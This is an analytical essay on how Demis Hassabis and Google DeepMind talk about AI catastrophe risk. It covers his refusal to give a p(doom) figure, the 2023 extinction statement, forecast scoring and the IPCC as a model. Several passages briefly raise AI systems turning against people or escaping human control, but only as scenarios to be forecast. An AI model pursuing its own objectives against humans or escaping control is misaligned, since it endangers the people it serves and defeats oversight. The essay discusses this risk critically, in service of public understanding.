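# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind's case for measured talk about AI risk

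## Who speaks for Google DeepMind and what they mean by measured talk

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and ran it, first as an independent company and then as part of Google, until 5 August 2026. He is now chair of Google DeepMind, the division of Google that builds the Gemini models, and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He believes AI could cure diseases but also endanger humanity, and he wants people to discuss both prospects without exaggerating either. He declines to give a probability of a bad outcome.

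Hassabis does most of the public talking, but two colleagues also matter. Shane Legg, another co-founder, was warning about machines smarter than people before DeepMind existed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined in the company's early days, now runs the division and oversees its models.

### From a safety lecture to a division of Google

Hassabis was a chess prodigy who wrote video games as a teenager, studied computer science at Cambridge and later earned a doctorate in neuroscience. When he pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, his plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He recalled in a conversation at Stanford that "people were quite confused" (McDowell, 2026).

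He used "intelligence" to mean artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to an October 2026 WSJ Magazine profile republished by Mint. A program that can only play Go doesn't qualify, even if it beats every human.

Safety was part of the project from the beginning. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and author of the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, told Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on AI safety. Legg projected there that by about 2030 machines would be cleverer than humans, would have their own objectives, and might start to threaten people. The third co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, now runs AI at Microsoft.

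Legg's worry is one form of catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby described two main routes to it. A hostile group could use a powerful system to harm people, for example by freezing a country's infrastructure with a cyberattack, leaving people without power and hungry. Or the system itself could turn against people, which was Legg's concern. Mallaby admitted that for his first couple of years on the book, he thought this sounded like science fiction because he saw no incentive for a smarter machine to harm anyone.

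Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million. By Mallaby's account, the sale came with the conditions that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes and that an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership would oversee it. Mallaby told Goldsmith that Google then "kind of reneged". Between 2016 and 2019, Hassabis fought privately and unsuccessfully for an independent safety board, an effort known inside the company as Project Mario. In April 2026, Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it, as Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted.

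The competitive position changed too. Hassabis had expected something like the Manhattan Project, with one laboratory doing the work. In Faster, Please!'s *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby, author of 'The Infinity Machine'*, Mallaby called that crazy in retrospect but natural in 2010, when all the world's serious believers in AI could fit into a single conference. The expectation also made safety look much easier, because a single laboratory in the lead could slow down without anyone overtaking it. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "This is war," Hassabis told Mallaby. Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023. In a staff note published at the time (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis put Kavukcuoglu in charge of a new scientific board and named Legg as one of the five people who would choose its members.

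### The reshuffle of 5 August 2026

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced Hassabis's new role in a message to staff. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a job that would let Hassabis "put his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI", and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on outside engagements. Hassabis wrote in the same piece that AGI felt close and that he wanted time for the big picture. He would also do more at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he runs within Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president, reporting to Pichai and responsible for Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

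When the announcement came, the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target, and Google had just lost a co-lead of Gemini to OpenAI and Hassabis's fellow Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Alphabet's shares closed down 4 percent. The reporting doesn't support the conclusion that Pichai pushed Hassabis out. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had forced him out and that he had never found much satisfaction in being a technology executive (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*), though people close to him would have reason to put it that way. Peers wrote in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day.

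Hassabis, who speaks most about the dangers of AI, is no longer in charge of building the models, and this affects how to interpret his statements. He advises Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai. Hassabis was head of the laboratory when he gave a warning in June 2026, but by the time he gave the same warning in September he was its chair, a role in which he can argue for a delay but does not run the work.

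### "Not all disaster, and not all nirvana"

"It's not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana," Hassabis said in the October profile. According to the profile, he considers the risks profound, thinks people can address them without overhyping them, and finds it irresponsible to raise problems without trying to solve them. "I'm very much in the solutions business," he said, adding that a person with no solution "probably" needs to work harder.

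These remarks contain two separate norms. The first, which is ordinary among scientists, is not to state the promise or the danger more strongly than the evidence allows. The second is to be useful, by raising a problem only if you are working on it. This norm has nothing to do with evidence, because a danger is just as large whether or not anyone has a remedy. The public presumably most needs to hear about the dangers without remedies. Hassabis asks only for an attempt at a solution, which demands much less than a solution, so a safety researcher who reports an unsolved problem easily meets the norm. A journalist, a worried voter or an employee who resigns in protest might not.

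The profile describes AI as deeply unpopular in America and Hassabis as bothered by this. His answer is to stop promising that AI will cure cancer and actually cure it, so that people feel the benefit. That is a decent ambition and also a plan for improving AI's reputation. In the same conversation, he said his estimate of the time until AGI keeps getting shorter, so he isn't playing down how soon any of this might matter.

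### Two readings, and how to tell them apart

Hassabis may be restrained because the evidence doesn't support saying more, because saying more would hurt him or Google, or for both reasons. A scientist who doesn't know how dangerous AI is, and who also works for a listed company, has two good reasons to choose moderate words, and may not know himself which one he is acting on.

A concern for reputation doesn't always lead a company to stay silent, either. Goldsmith suggested to Mallaby that laboratories ask for regulation partly as insurance, so that if something goes wrong, they can say they asked and the government didn't act. A frightening statement can therefore serve a company just as a soothing one can, and the tone of a single interview is weak evidence of its motives. It might help to look for situations in which the two motives would lead to different behaviour, and four questions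 seem useful for this.

Someone who cares only about evidence should hold claims about miracle cures and claims about extinction to the same standard. Asked in the profile whether AI could cure cancer, Hassabis said he saw no insurmountable obstacles, only "hard things, but not impossible things". The same words could describe an AI catastrophe. If he is regularly bold about benefits and guarded about harms, that supports the reputational reading, though not decisively, because the evidence for benefits may really be stronger. AlphaFold exists and works, whereas an AI catastrophe has never happened.

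It is often impossible to tell whether Hassabis is responding to the evidence or to the company's interest, because both would lead him to say the same thing. If a competitor's system did something alarming, he would have new evidence of danger and also a commercial reason to talk about it. His response to an alarming result from Gemini would be far more informative, because a cautious scientist should respond in the same way, but he would have a commercial reason to say less.

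A request to stick to the evidence is only as good as the evidence available, and Google DeepMind holds much of what is known about its own models. If it published its bad results promptly, calling for measured talk would mean asking everyone to read them. If it withheld them, outsiders would sound speculative even when they were right. This concerns the institution more than Hassabis, who could be entirely candid in interviews while other people at Google decided what to publish.

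In Brunswick's *Can a Great Person Be Good?*, Mallaby said he thinks Hassabis would be happy for governments to constrain every laboratory, including his own, but doesn't want to constrain himself and watch competitors get ahead. There is a respectable argument for this position. Mallaby said the world is no safer if two laboratories are careful and three are not. So a refusal to act alone is fairly weak evidence about sincerity. Acting alone at a real disadvantage would be strong evidence of it, because a better reputation would seldom make up for the disadvantage.

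This has some force for Google's open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Mallaby told Goldsmith that such models are dangerous by Hassabis's own analysis and that Google releases them anyway. In his message of 5 August, Pichai listed more than 900 million downloads of Gemma, Google's open-weight family, among the company's successes. The collective-action defence still applies, since Chinese laboratories would go on releasing their own models, but it requires believing that Google's contribution makes no difference.

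### What his biographer concluded

Mallaby is the best-placed outside observer. He spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis, many of them in an empty room above a pub in north London, and interviewed about a hundred other people. He let Hassabis comment on the manuscript but did not promise to change anything. He is not a detached observer, though. Fortune (2026) reported that the two men appeared together at a London event in April 2026, where Mallaby called Hassabis "the most interesting figure in AI".

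Mallaby is convinced that Hassabis means what he says about safety, but some of his reasons are weak. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he cited Hassabis's religious upbringing and a story about Hassabis listening politely while a publisher with no technical background explained to him how to build AI. The founding story is weak evidence too. As Mallaby himself told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, OpenAI set out to be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic set out to be safer than OpenAI. If every laboratory in the race began with a promise of safety, we can't use that promise to tell which founders were sincere.

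What Hassabis did privately, such as Project Mario, is better evidence. In 2023, he also privately suggested to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that Britain host an international meeting on AI safety and invite China, which led to the summit at Bletchley Park that November. Mallaby learned of both from people other than Hassabis. When Mallaby found out about Project Mario, Hassabis's general counsel tried to tell him that he wasn't allowed to publish it.

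If Hassabis mainly wanted to look responsible, he would surely have mentioned these things to his biographer, so they are evidence that his concern is real. But the secrecy about Project Mario also spared Google a public account of how it had treated its promises on safety. Hassabis apparently cared enough about safety to fight his employer for three years, and was also loyal or prudent enough to want the fight kept secret. Mallaby contrasts this with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues with the Pentagon in public. Asked how the leaders would behave under pressure, Mallaby guessed that Amodei was the most likely to choose safety and Sam Altman of OpenAI the most likely to choose speed, with Hassabis somewhere in between.

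Mallaby criticises the result more than he criticises Hassabis. Speaking with Goldsmith, he raised the word "hypocrisy" for someone who calls a technology dangerous while racing to build it, then partly withdrew it because the race would continue if Hassabis left for a professorship. According to Mallaby, Hassabis argues that working within Google gives him a say in decisions and lets him speak up for safety when it matters. Mallaby called this "a sort of flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world".

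Mallaby spoke again after the reshuffle, in Chatham House's September interview *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). According to Infobae's *Sebastian Mallaby advirtió que la humanidad atraviesa un momento de peligro* (2026), he said the August change came about because Hassabis had achieved his goal of building frontier AI and now wanted to concentrate on making sure that people use it safely. This fits the notes to staff reasonably well. It may be a little generous, because the reasons that AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) quoted from Hassabis's public post were long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs, such as curing disease.

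The move also weakens Hassabis's reassurance to the public. In the Brunswick discussion in April, Mallaby summarised what Hassabis could still offer after his other plans for safety had failed: trust me, because with my hands on the wheel I will drive responsibly. If Albergotti's sources are right, Hassabis had by then spent months handing control to Kavukcuoglu. He formally gave it up in August, so any promise about how Google DeepMind will behave now has to come from Kavukcuoglu and Pichai.

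## The 2023 extinction statement and the refusal to put a number on the risk

In January 2023, before most people had used AI, Time published an interview with Hassabis titled *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*. He said AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage human civilisation. He urged competitors not to move fast and break things, Facebook's old motto for releasing technology first and repairing the harm later. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

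He gave that interview in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as Perrigo recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025). So he wasn't complaining about a rival that had just overtaken him. But DeepMind was then among the leading laboratories, so it had something to gain if the others slowed down.

On 30 May 2023 Hassabis signed a much starker statement, a single sentence released by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists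 Hassabis and Legg among the signatories, along with Lila Ibrahim, then Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

The Center wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many of their colleagues were worried. A short sentence suits that purpose because people who otherwise disagree can sign it. It also commits them to little, since it gives no probability, date or remedy. The comparison with nuclear war doesn't imply a probability either, because extinction would be so much worse than most wars or pandemics that even a small chance of it might belong on the list. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two could both have signed honestly.

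The same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Hassabis risked fairly little by signing. His main rivals signed too, so Google looked no more dangerous than they did, and nothing in the text would have slowed Google down. Still, a company that mainly wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to choose the word "extinction", so the signature is modest evidence that he meant it. It doesn't show how big he thinks the risk is.

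### What Hassabis says when people ask for a number

The figure people usually ask for is p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Hassabis for his in July 2025. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he replied that he didn't have one, because "it would imply a level of precision that is not there". He called p(doom) a slightly ridiculous notion and said he didn't know how other people get their figures. He would say only that the risk is "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible", which he found sobering enough.

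Hassabis declined to put a number on the risk because he thought nobody knew what AI systems would be able to do, how fast they would advance or how controllable they would be. Some of the problems may be much easier than researchers guessed, and others harder. He wanted scientists to define the risks more precisely and thought the work probably needed ten times the effort it was getting. So he treats the uncertainty as something research could reduce.

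He took the same position at a summit in San Francisco in December 2025. According to *Demis Hassabis warns about AI*, he said the risk of a catastrophe was above zero and that nobody could quantify it precisely. He was more specific on narrower questions. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) quoted him as saying that cyberattacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now", and that AGI was "like 5 to 10 years away". By May 2026, he thought AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

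If the lack of a precedent rules out a number for the danger, it would seem to rule out a date for AGI too, since AGI has never arrived before and experts disagree fiercely about when it will. Hassabis could answer that developers can extrapolate a date from years of measured progress, while nobody has comparable data on whether people will stay in control. That seems right, but it would justify giving a much wider range for the danger than for the date, not declining to give a range at all.

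Because Hassabis gives dates, readers can see that he changed his mind about them in less than six months. His description of the danger as "non-zero" would be true whether he were now twice as worried as he was in July 2025 or half as worried, so readers can't use it to tell whether his view of the danger has changed.

Ibrahim, now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, talks in the same way. In August 2026 she said that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be "just me guessing". In *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026), she said it would be irresponsible not to talk about the risk. She was just as sceptical of Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, so in that interview, at least, she held optimistic and pessimistic predictions to the same standard. Hassabis was less even-handed with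 Fridman. He refused to quantify the risk, but in the same conversation he said AI's impact would probably be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster.

### Colleagues and competitors who did answer

Legg gave figures in 2011, about a year after DeepMind was founded and before Google bought it. The *Interview Series On Risks From AI* asked AI researchers how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg said the answer depended on definitions. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5 percent, maybe 50 percent", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

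This answer supports both readings of Hassabis. Legg was saying that nobody knew the probability long before he or Hassabis had to consider Google's share price, so the company's scepticism about precise figures looks genuine. But Legg gave a range even while admitting he didn't know, whereas Hassabis and Ibrahim make the same admission without giving one. The evidence has hardly become so much worse since 2011 that a range is no longer possible, but the audience has become much larger.

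News reports have credited Sundar Pichai with a judgement of the risk that he may not have made. On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10 percent and Pichai gave no figure, according to El Cronista. PPC Land (2025) reported that Pichai acknowledged "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Yet in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, the words "that doesn't mean I think" come immediately before that phrase. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) replaced them with an ellipsis. If we take the full sentence literally, Pichai was denying that the risk is high. He may have misspoken, since he went on to say "But I have a lot of faith in humanity", and that "but" makes more sense after conceding a danger than after denying one. The transcript is also marked as possibly containing errors, so it would be a mistake to count the remark as an estimate.

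Pichai argues that if p(doom) is really high, all of humanity will at some point unite to bring it down, so the risk has a "self-modulating aspect". This can only work if people learn in time that the risk is high. They will depend heavily on the few who understand the technology to tell them, and an expert who only calls the risk "non-zero" hasn't told them whether it is high. If Pichai is right, informed people have a reason to publish their estimates.

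Amodei was more forthcoming in September 2025, though he said he hated the term p(doom). He told an audience in Washington that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of them going really, really well, Axios reported. That leaves no room for outcomes in between, and "really, really badly" isn't a defined event, so his estimate is less precise than it sounds.

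Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, as Royle noted. Musk has gone as high as 20 percent. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said the chance of extinction within the next decade was over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton and Hubinger at least name an event and a period, so it is clear what would make their forecasts come true. It is less clear whether anyone could ever tell that the percentages were right.

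### Why nobody can keep score

People judge forecasters partly by their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. Suppose a weather forecaster says on a hundred days that there is a 10 percent chance of rain. She is well calibrated if it rains on about ten of those days, but not if it rains on forty. No single day could show this, because a 10 percent chance is compatible with both rain and sunshine.

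A common measure called the Brier score makes the comparison exact. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Over a hundred days with ten days of rain, the forecaster who always said 10 percent averages 0.09, and a colleague who always said 30 percent averages 0.13. Over enough days, the better forecaster gets the lower average.

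Forecasts of AI catastrophe can be tested on only one case. If one expert says 10 percent and another says 20 percent, and the catastrophe doesn't happen, their scores are 0.01 and 0.04, so the expert who said 10 percent appears to have forecast better. But the other expert also thought a catastrophe was unlikely, so the outcome is very weak evidence for one estimate over the other. Someone who began by thinking the two equally credible should now favour the lower estimate by only about 53 to 47.

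Only survivors can check a forecast of human extinction, and to them the lowest estimate will always look best. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent will look like a false alarm to anyone who looks back at it. An expert who wants to be remembered as sensible therefore has a reason to give a low estimate or none, whatever he believes.

Experts can partly get round this by forecasting nearer events. In 2011 Legg also gave dates for human-level machine intelligence, with a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. As he had thought likely, it did not arrive by 2018. He now considers a "minimal AGI" possible as early as 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. His 2011 median could therefore prove fairly accurate. Accurate dates would be some reason to trust his judgement about danger, though probably not a strong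 one, because a person can know roughly when a machine will arrive without knowing whether anyone can control it.

An example in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* suggests that a probability can be meaningful even without a track record to check it against. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk at the time, because people had to give it some probability based on what they knew then. A probability in this sense summarizes what someone knows. Hassabis is right that nobody has measured p(doom), but people who give honest estimates don't claim to have done so. His better objection is that he can't see where the figures come from. Estimates based on so little may reflect the temperament of the person giving them more than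 they reflect anything about AI.

### What a rough number would be for

Someone deciding whether to take a precaution needs to know roughly how likely the catastrophe is. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe without the precaution, and L the loss it would cause. The precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk.

Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is C + (1 − r)pL, because you pay for the precaution and still face the risk that remains. The precaution is worth having when it makes the expected loss smaller, which works out as

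p > C / (rL).

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the precaution removes a fifth of the risk. The precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5 percent. At a risk of 0.1 percent, it saves an expected 0.2 units, which is less than it costs, while at 2 percent it saves an expected 4. Both risks are non-zero, so a government official who is told only that the risk is "non-zero" can't tell whether the precaution is worth taking.

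"Probably non-negligible" is more useful if it means the risk is large enough to act on. Hassabis's recommendations also imply something about his estimate of p. Anyone who calls for ten times more safety research presumably believes the risk is above the threshold for that research. A more expensive precaution usually has a higher threshold. If slowing down the whole industry cost 50 units and halved the risk, it would be worthwhile only when p exceeded 10 percent. On these invented figures, a person who wants the research now and the slowdown only if things get worse is behaving as if p were between 0.5 and 10 percent. Without naming a number, Hassabis could still say how bad things would have to look before he wanted a slowdown.

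Hassabis has a good reply, which is that extinction would be far worse than 1,000 times the cost of a research programme. If the loss were a million units, the threshold for the cheap precaution would fall to 0.0005 percent, and knowing that the risk is "non-zero" would be nearly enough to justify it. But the threshold for the slowdown would also fall, to 0.01 percent, and Hassabis would have to explain why he doesn't want one immediately. He would presumably say that delay would also do great harm, because AI could cure diseases. That raises C and therefore the threshold, so the size of p matters again.

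### Reasons to keep quiet, and what a range would fix

Besides false precision, giving a number risks what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's later judgements shift towards a figure they have heard. Amodei's 25 percent is from September 2025. Royle repeated it in August 2026 and Axios repeated it in September, even though Axios also wrote that the world underlying such estimates had changed dramatically in a year. If Hassabis publicly said 5 percent, reporters would probably attach it to his name for years.

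Experts also disagree about the assumptions behind their risk estimates. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dismissed the idea of general intelligence based on language models as "complete BS", and Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect". People who disagree about whether today's methods lead to AGI will mean quite different things by their estimates of doom, and averaging those estimates would hide the disagreement.

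A single p(doom) also combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about people, because the danger depends on what people do. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, avoided this by saying he expects permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, meaning better methods for making an AI system do what people intend. This conditional claim is more informative than a percentage alone because it shows developers what would change the outcome. Hassabis could make similar claims without mentioning p(doom).

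The public may also interpret a number differently than researchers do. Axios explained that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Many people treated Hubinger's statement as either a blunder or a scare campaign before Anthropic's IPO. Both a scientist who wants the public to understand him and an executive who wants to protect his company have good reason to avoid that reaction, so the episode doesn't show which concern motivates Hassabis.

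Vague words don't solve the problem. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that researchers "shook the world" by acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. Hassabis had already been using the word "non-zero" for over a year. Mathematically, it rules out almost nothing, but a frightened reader can take it as an admission of danger.

Most of these objections are much weaker against a range than against a single figure. Nobody could accuse Legg of false precision for saying 5 to 50 percent. The IPCC, the UN climate panel that Hassabis holds up as a model, attaches ranges of probability to words such as "likely". Even a very wide range can guide a decision. Suppose you think p is either 0.1 percent or 10 percent and can't say which is more likely. The average is about 5 percent, ten times the 0.5 percent threshold for the cheap precaution,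 so the precaution is worth taking. The average is all you need because the expected saving is proportional to p, and here the average comes almost entirely from the 10 percent figure.

Legg's range was for AI that people build badly. If you thought there was a one-in-ten chance of that, and ignored every other route to extinction, his figures would give an overall risk of 0.5 to 5 percent. You could dispute the one in ten or Legg's figures. No one can dispute "non-zero", because no outcome, even a century of perfectly safe AI, would prove it wrong.

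So Hassabis has good reason to refuse to give a single figure. But lack of evidence is a poor reason to refuse even a wide range, and here the reputational explanation looks more plausible, because journalists would put the upper end of any range honest enough to be useful in the headline.

### From uncertainty to optimism

In July 2026, a few weeks before he stepped down as chief executive, Hassabis used the same uncertainty to argue for cautious optimism about AI. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that nobody knows for sure what will happen and even the experts disagree. With this much uncertainty and such high stakes, he argued, cautious optimism is "the sensible and correct strategy". He had told Fridman a year earlier that it was the only rational approach.

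The premises are hard to dispute, but optimism doesn't follow from them if it means believing that things will probably go well. Someone who doesn't know how large a risk is can't conclude that it is small. The uncertainty and the stakes would support his sentence equally well if you replaced "optimism" with "pessimism".

Hassabis calls it a strategy, though, so perhaps he means a plan to keep building carefully. The alternative is to wait. He told Fridman that the stakes are huge both ways, and that he would be really worried about humanity's other problems, such as climate and ageing, if AI weren't on the way. This is a serious argument against never building AGI. It is a weaker argument against building it later, because most of the benefits would still arrive, while extinction is permanent. Delay would still mean that some people die of diseases before a cure arrives. Whether their deaths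 outweigh the reduction in risk depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the delay would remove. The argument for pressing on therefore depends on at least a rough estimate of p, which Hassabis declines to give.

The essay does give another reason for optimism, which is Hassabis's belief in human ingenuity. He is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space" to get the next step right. He then writes that, as a field and as a society, "we aren't doing that". By his own account, the condition for his confidence isn't met, which is a reason to worry now, even if he would be hopeful about a slower and better coordinated world.

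Hassabis's premises support his caution, and the policies he draws from the argument are mostly cautious, including tests before release and a coordinated slowdown if necessary. His optimism seems to come from a belief he states in the same essay, where he writes that he has always had a deep conviction that AGI would be enormously beneficial if people built it responsibly. One could sensibly defend the optimism as a way of getting people to act, since those who think disaster is inevitable may not try to prevent it, but that defense isn't evidence about AI.

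## The comparison with climate change and the IPCC

In October 2023, about a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that AI's dangers should be taken as seriously as climate change. He said countries had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and were living with the consequences. DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quoted his conclusion: "We can't afford the same delay with AI."

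Hassabis wanted to start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments. He also hoped to see equivalents of the CERN physics laboratory and the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had recently suggested an IPCC for AI too.

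The IPCC reports research findings to governments, which decide how to respond. It has no oversight role, although Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023) described Hassabis's proposal for a similar AI body as one for international oversight. The IPCC has existed since 1988, so much of the delay that Hassabis complained about happened while it was publishing its reports. An IPCC for AI might likewise give governments an excellent account of the danger without getting them to do much about it. Hassabis could reply that he proposed it only as a first step, and that the world might have done even less about the climate without the IPCC.

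By February 2025 Hassabis was citing climate change as a reason for pessimism. He was in Paris for an international AI summit, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué on AI safety that critics had already faulted for having no enforceable commitments. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that rules for AI only work when most nations agree to them, and that agreement seemed "very difficult for the world to do". He added, "Just look at climate." He saw less cooperation than before, which he thought was a bad sign.

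Hassabis told Axios that the rules have to be international because otherwise nations will compete, but he had no specific plan for getting them to cooperate. His worry about competition is reasonable, since British rules don't bind a laboratory in China. But his argument would also suit a company that wanted no rules at all, because if only international rules will do and nations rarely agree on them, nobody will have to follow any for a long time.

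### How the IPCC reaches its conclusions

The IPCC's authors assess research that other people have done. Governments and observer organisations draw up lists of experts, and the panel's scientific officers choose the authors from those lists. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that the authors write a first draft and experts from around the world comment on it. The authors then write a second draft and a short Summary for Policymakers, which experts and governments comment on. The authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC eventually publishes them all with the authors' replies.

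Governments then meet to endorse the report. They discuss the summary line by line until they agree on it, while the authors who drafted it check that any change is consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments "accept" the chapters without debating their wording. Acceptance means that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced. After that, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the authors can change the chapters only to make minor edits or to keep them consistent with the summary.

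This lets any government push for a weaker sentence, but a government that has agreed to a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few scientists. This could matter a lot for AI. When a company warns about its own technology, critics can call the warning marketing, as they did with the extinction statement. They would find that harder if the American and Chinese governments had both approved the same warning word by word.

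The IPCC also has rules for describing uncertainty, which help in judging how Hassabis talks about it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes likelihood, the probability of an outcome, from confidence, which is how far a report's authors trust a finding. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on how good the evidence is and how well the experts agree. For example, you can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but a stranger's claim that a particular horse has a 90 percent chance of winning deserves very low confidence.

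### Where "non-zero" falls on the scale

The IPCC's likelihood scale has seven terms with overlapping probability ranges, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Hassabis told Lex Fridman that the risk was "definitely non-zero". The last column of this table shows which part of each range his description excludes.

| IPCC term | Probability | What "non-zero" excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Nothing |
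| Very likely | 90–100% | Nothing |
| Likely | 66–100% | Nothing |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Nothing |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Exactly 0% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Exactly 0% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Exactly 0% |

So a non-zero risk could be anything from exceptionally unlikely to virtually certain. Hassabis's other phrase, "probably non-negligible", presumably excludes some of the bottom row, but we can't tell how much without knowing how small a risk he would consider negligible.

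The IPCC's terms can mislead when the outcome is extinction. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance within three decades would count as "unlikely", which sounds far more comforting than he intends. Mastrandrea and colleagues noted evidence that readers interpret the terms differently depending on how bad the consequences seem, and they preferred a numerical range when authors had enough information to give one.

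The bottom of the scale is also too coarse. A risk of one in a hundred and a risk of one in a billion are both "exceptionally unlikely", although the difference matters enormously for extinction. An official who knew only that a catastrophe was exceptionally unlikely couldn't tell whether the risk exceeded 0.5 percent, the threshold for paying for the cheap precaution in the earlier example.

Climate scientists have also had trouble with the system. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reported criticism that IPCC authors had applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were still unclear. If Hassabis adopted the IPCC's vocabulary, he would still have to explain what he meant by it.

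### What an IPCC author would write instead

The guidance for IPCC authors contains a better defence of Hassabis's refusal to give a probability than the one he usually gives. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to assign even a level of confidence, let alone a probability, when scientists understand a process poorly or can't measure it. Permanent loss of control over AI seems to qualify, because there is no past case to study and experts disagree about whether today's methods lead to AGI.

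The authors still have to state how much evidence there is, how far experts agree, which factors govern the outcome and what to watch for. They also have to give what the guidance calls a traceable account, a description of the evidence and reasoning behind each judgement. An entry on AI might read: "There is limited evidence and low agreement on whether people could keep control of systems much more capable than themselves. The answer depends heavily on whether methods for controlling today's systems continue to work on stronger ones."

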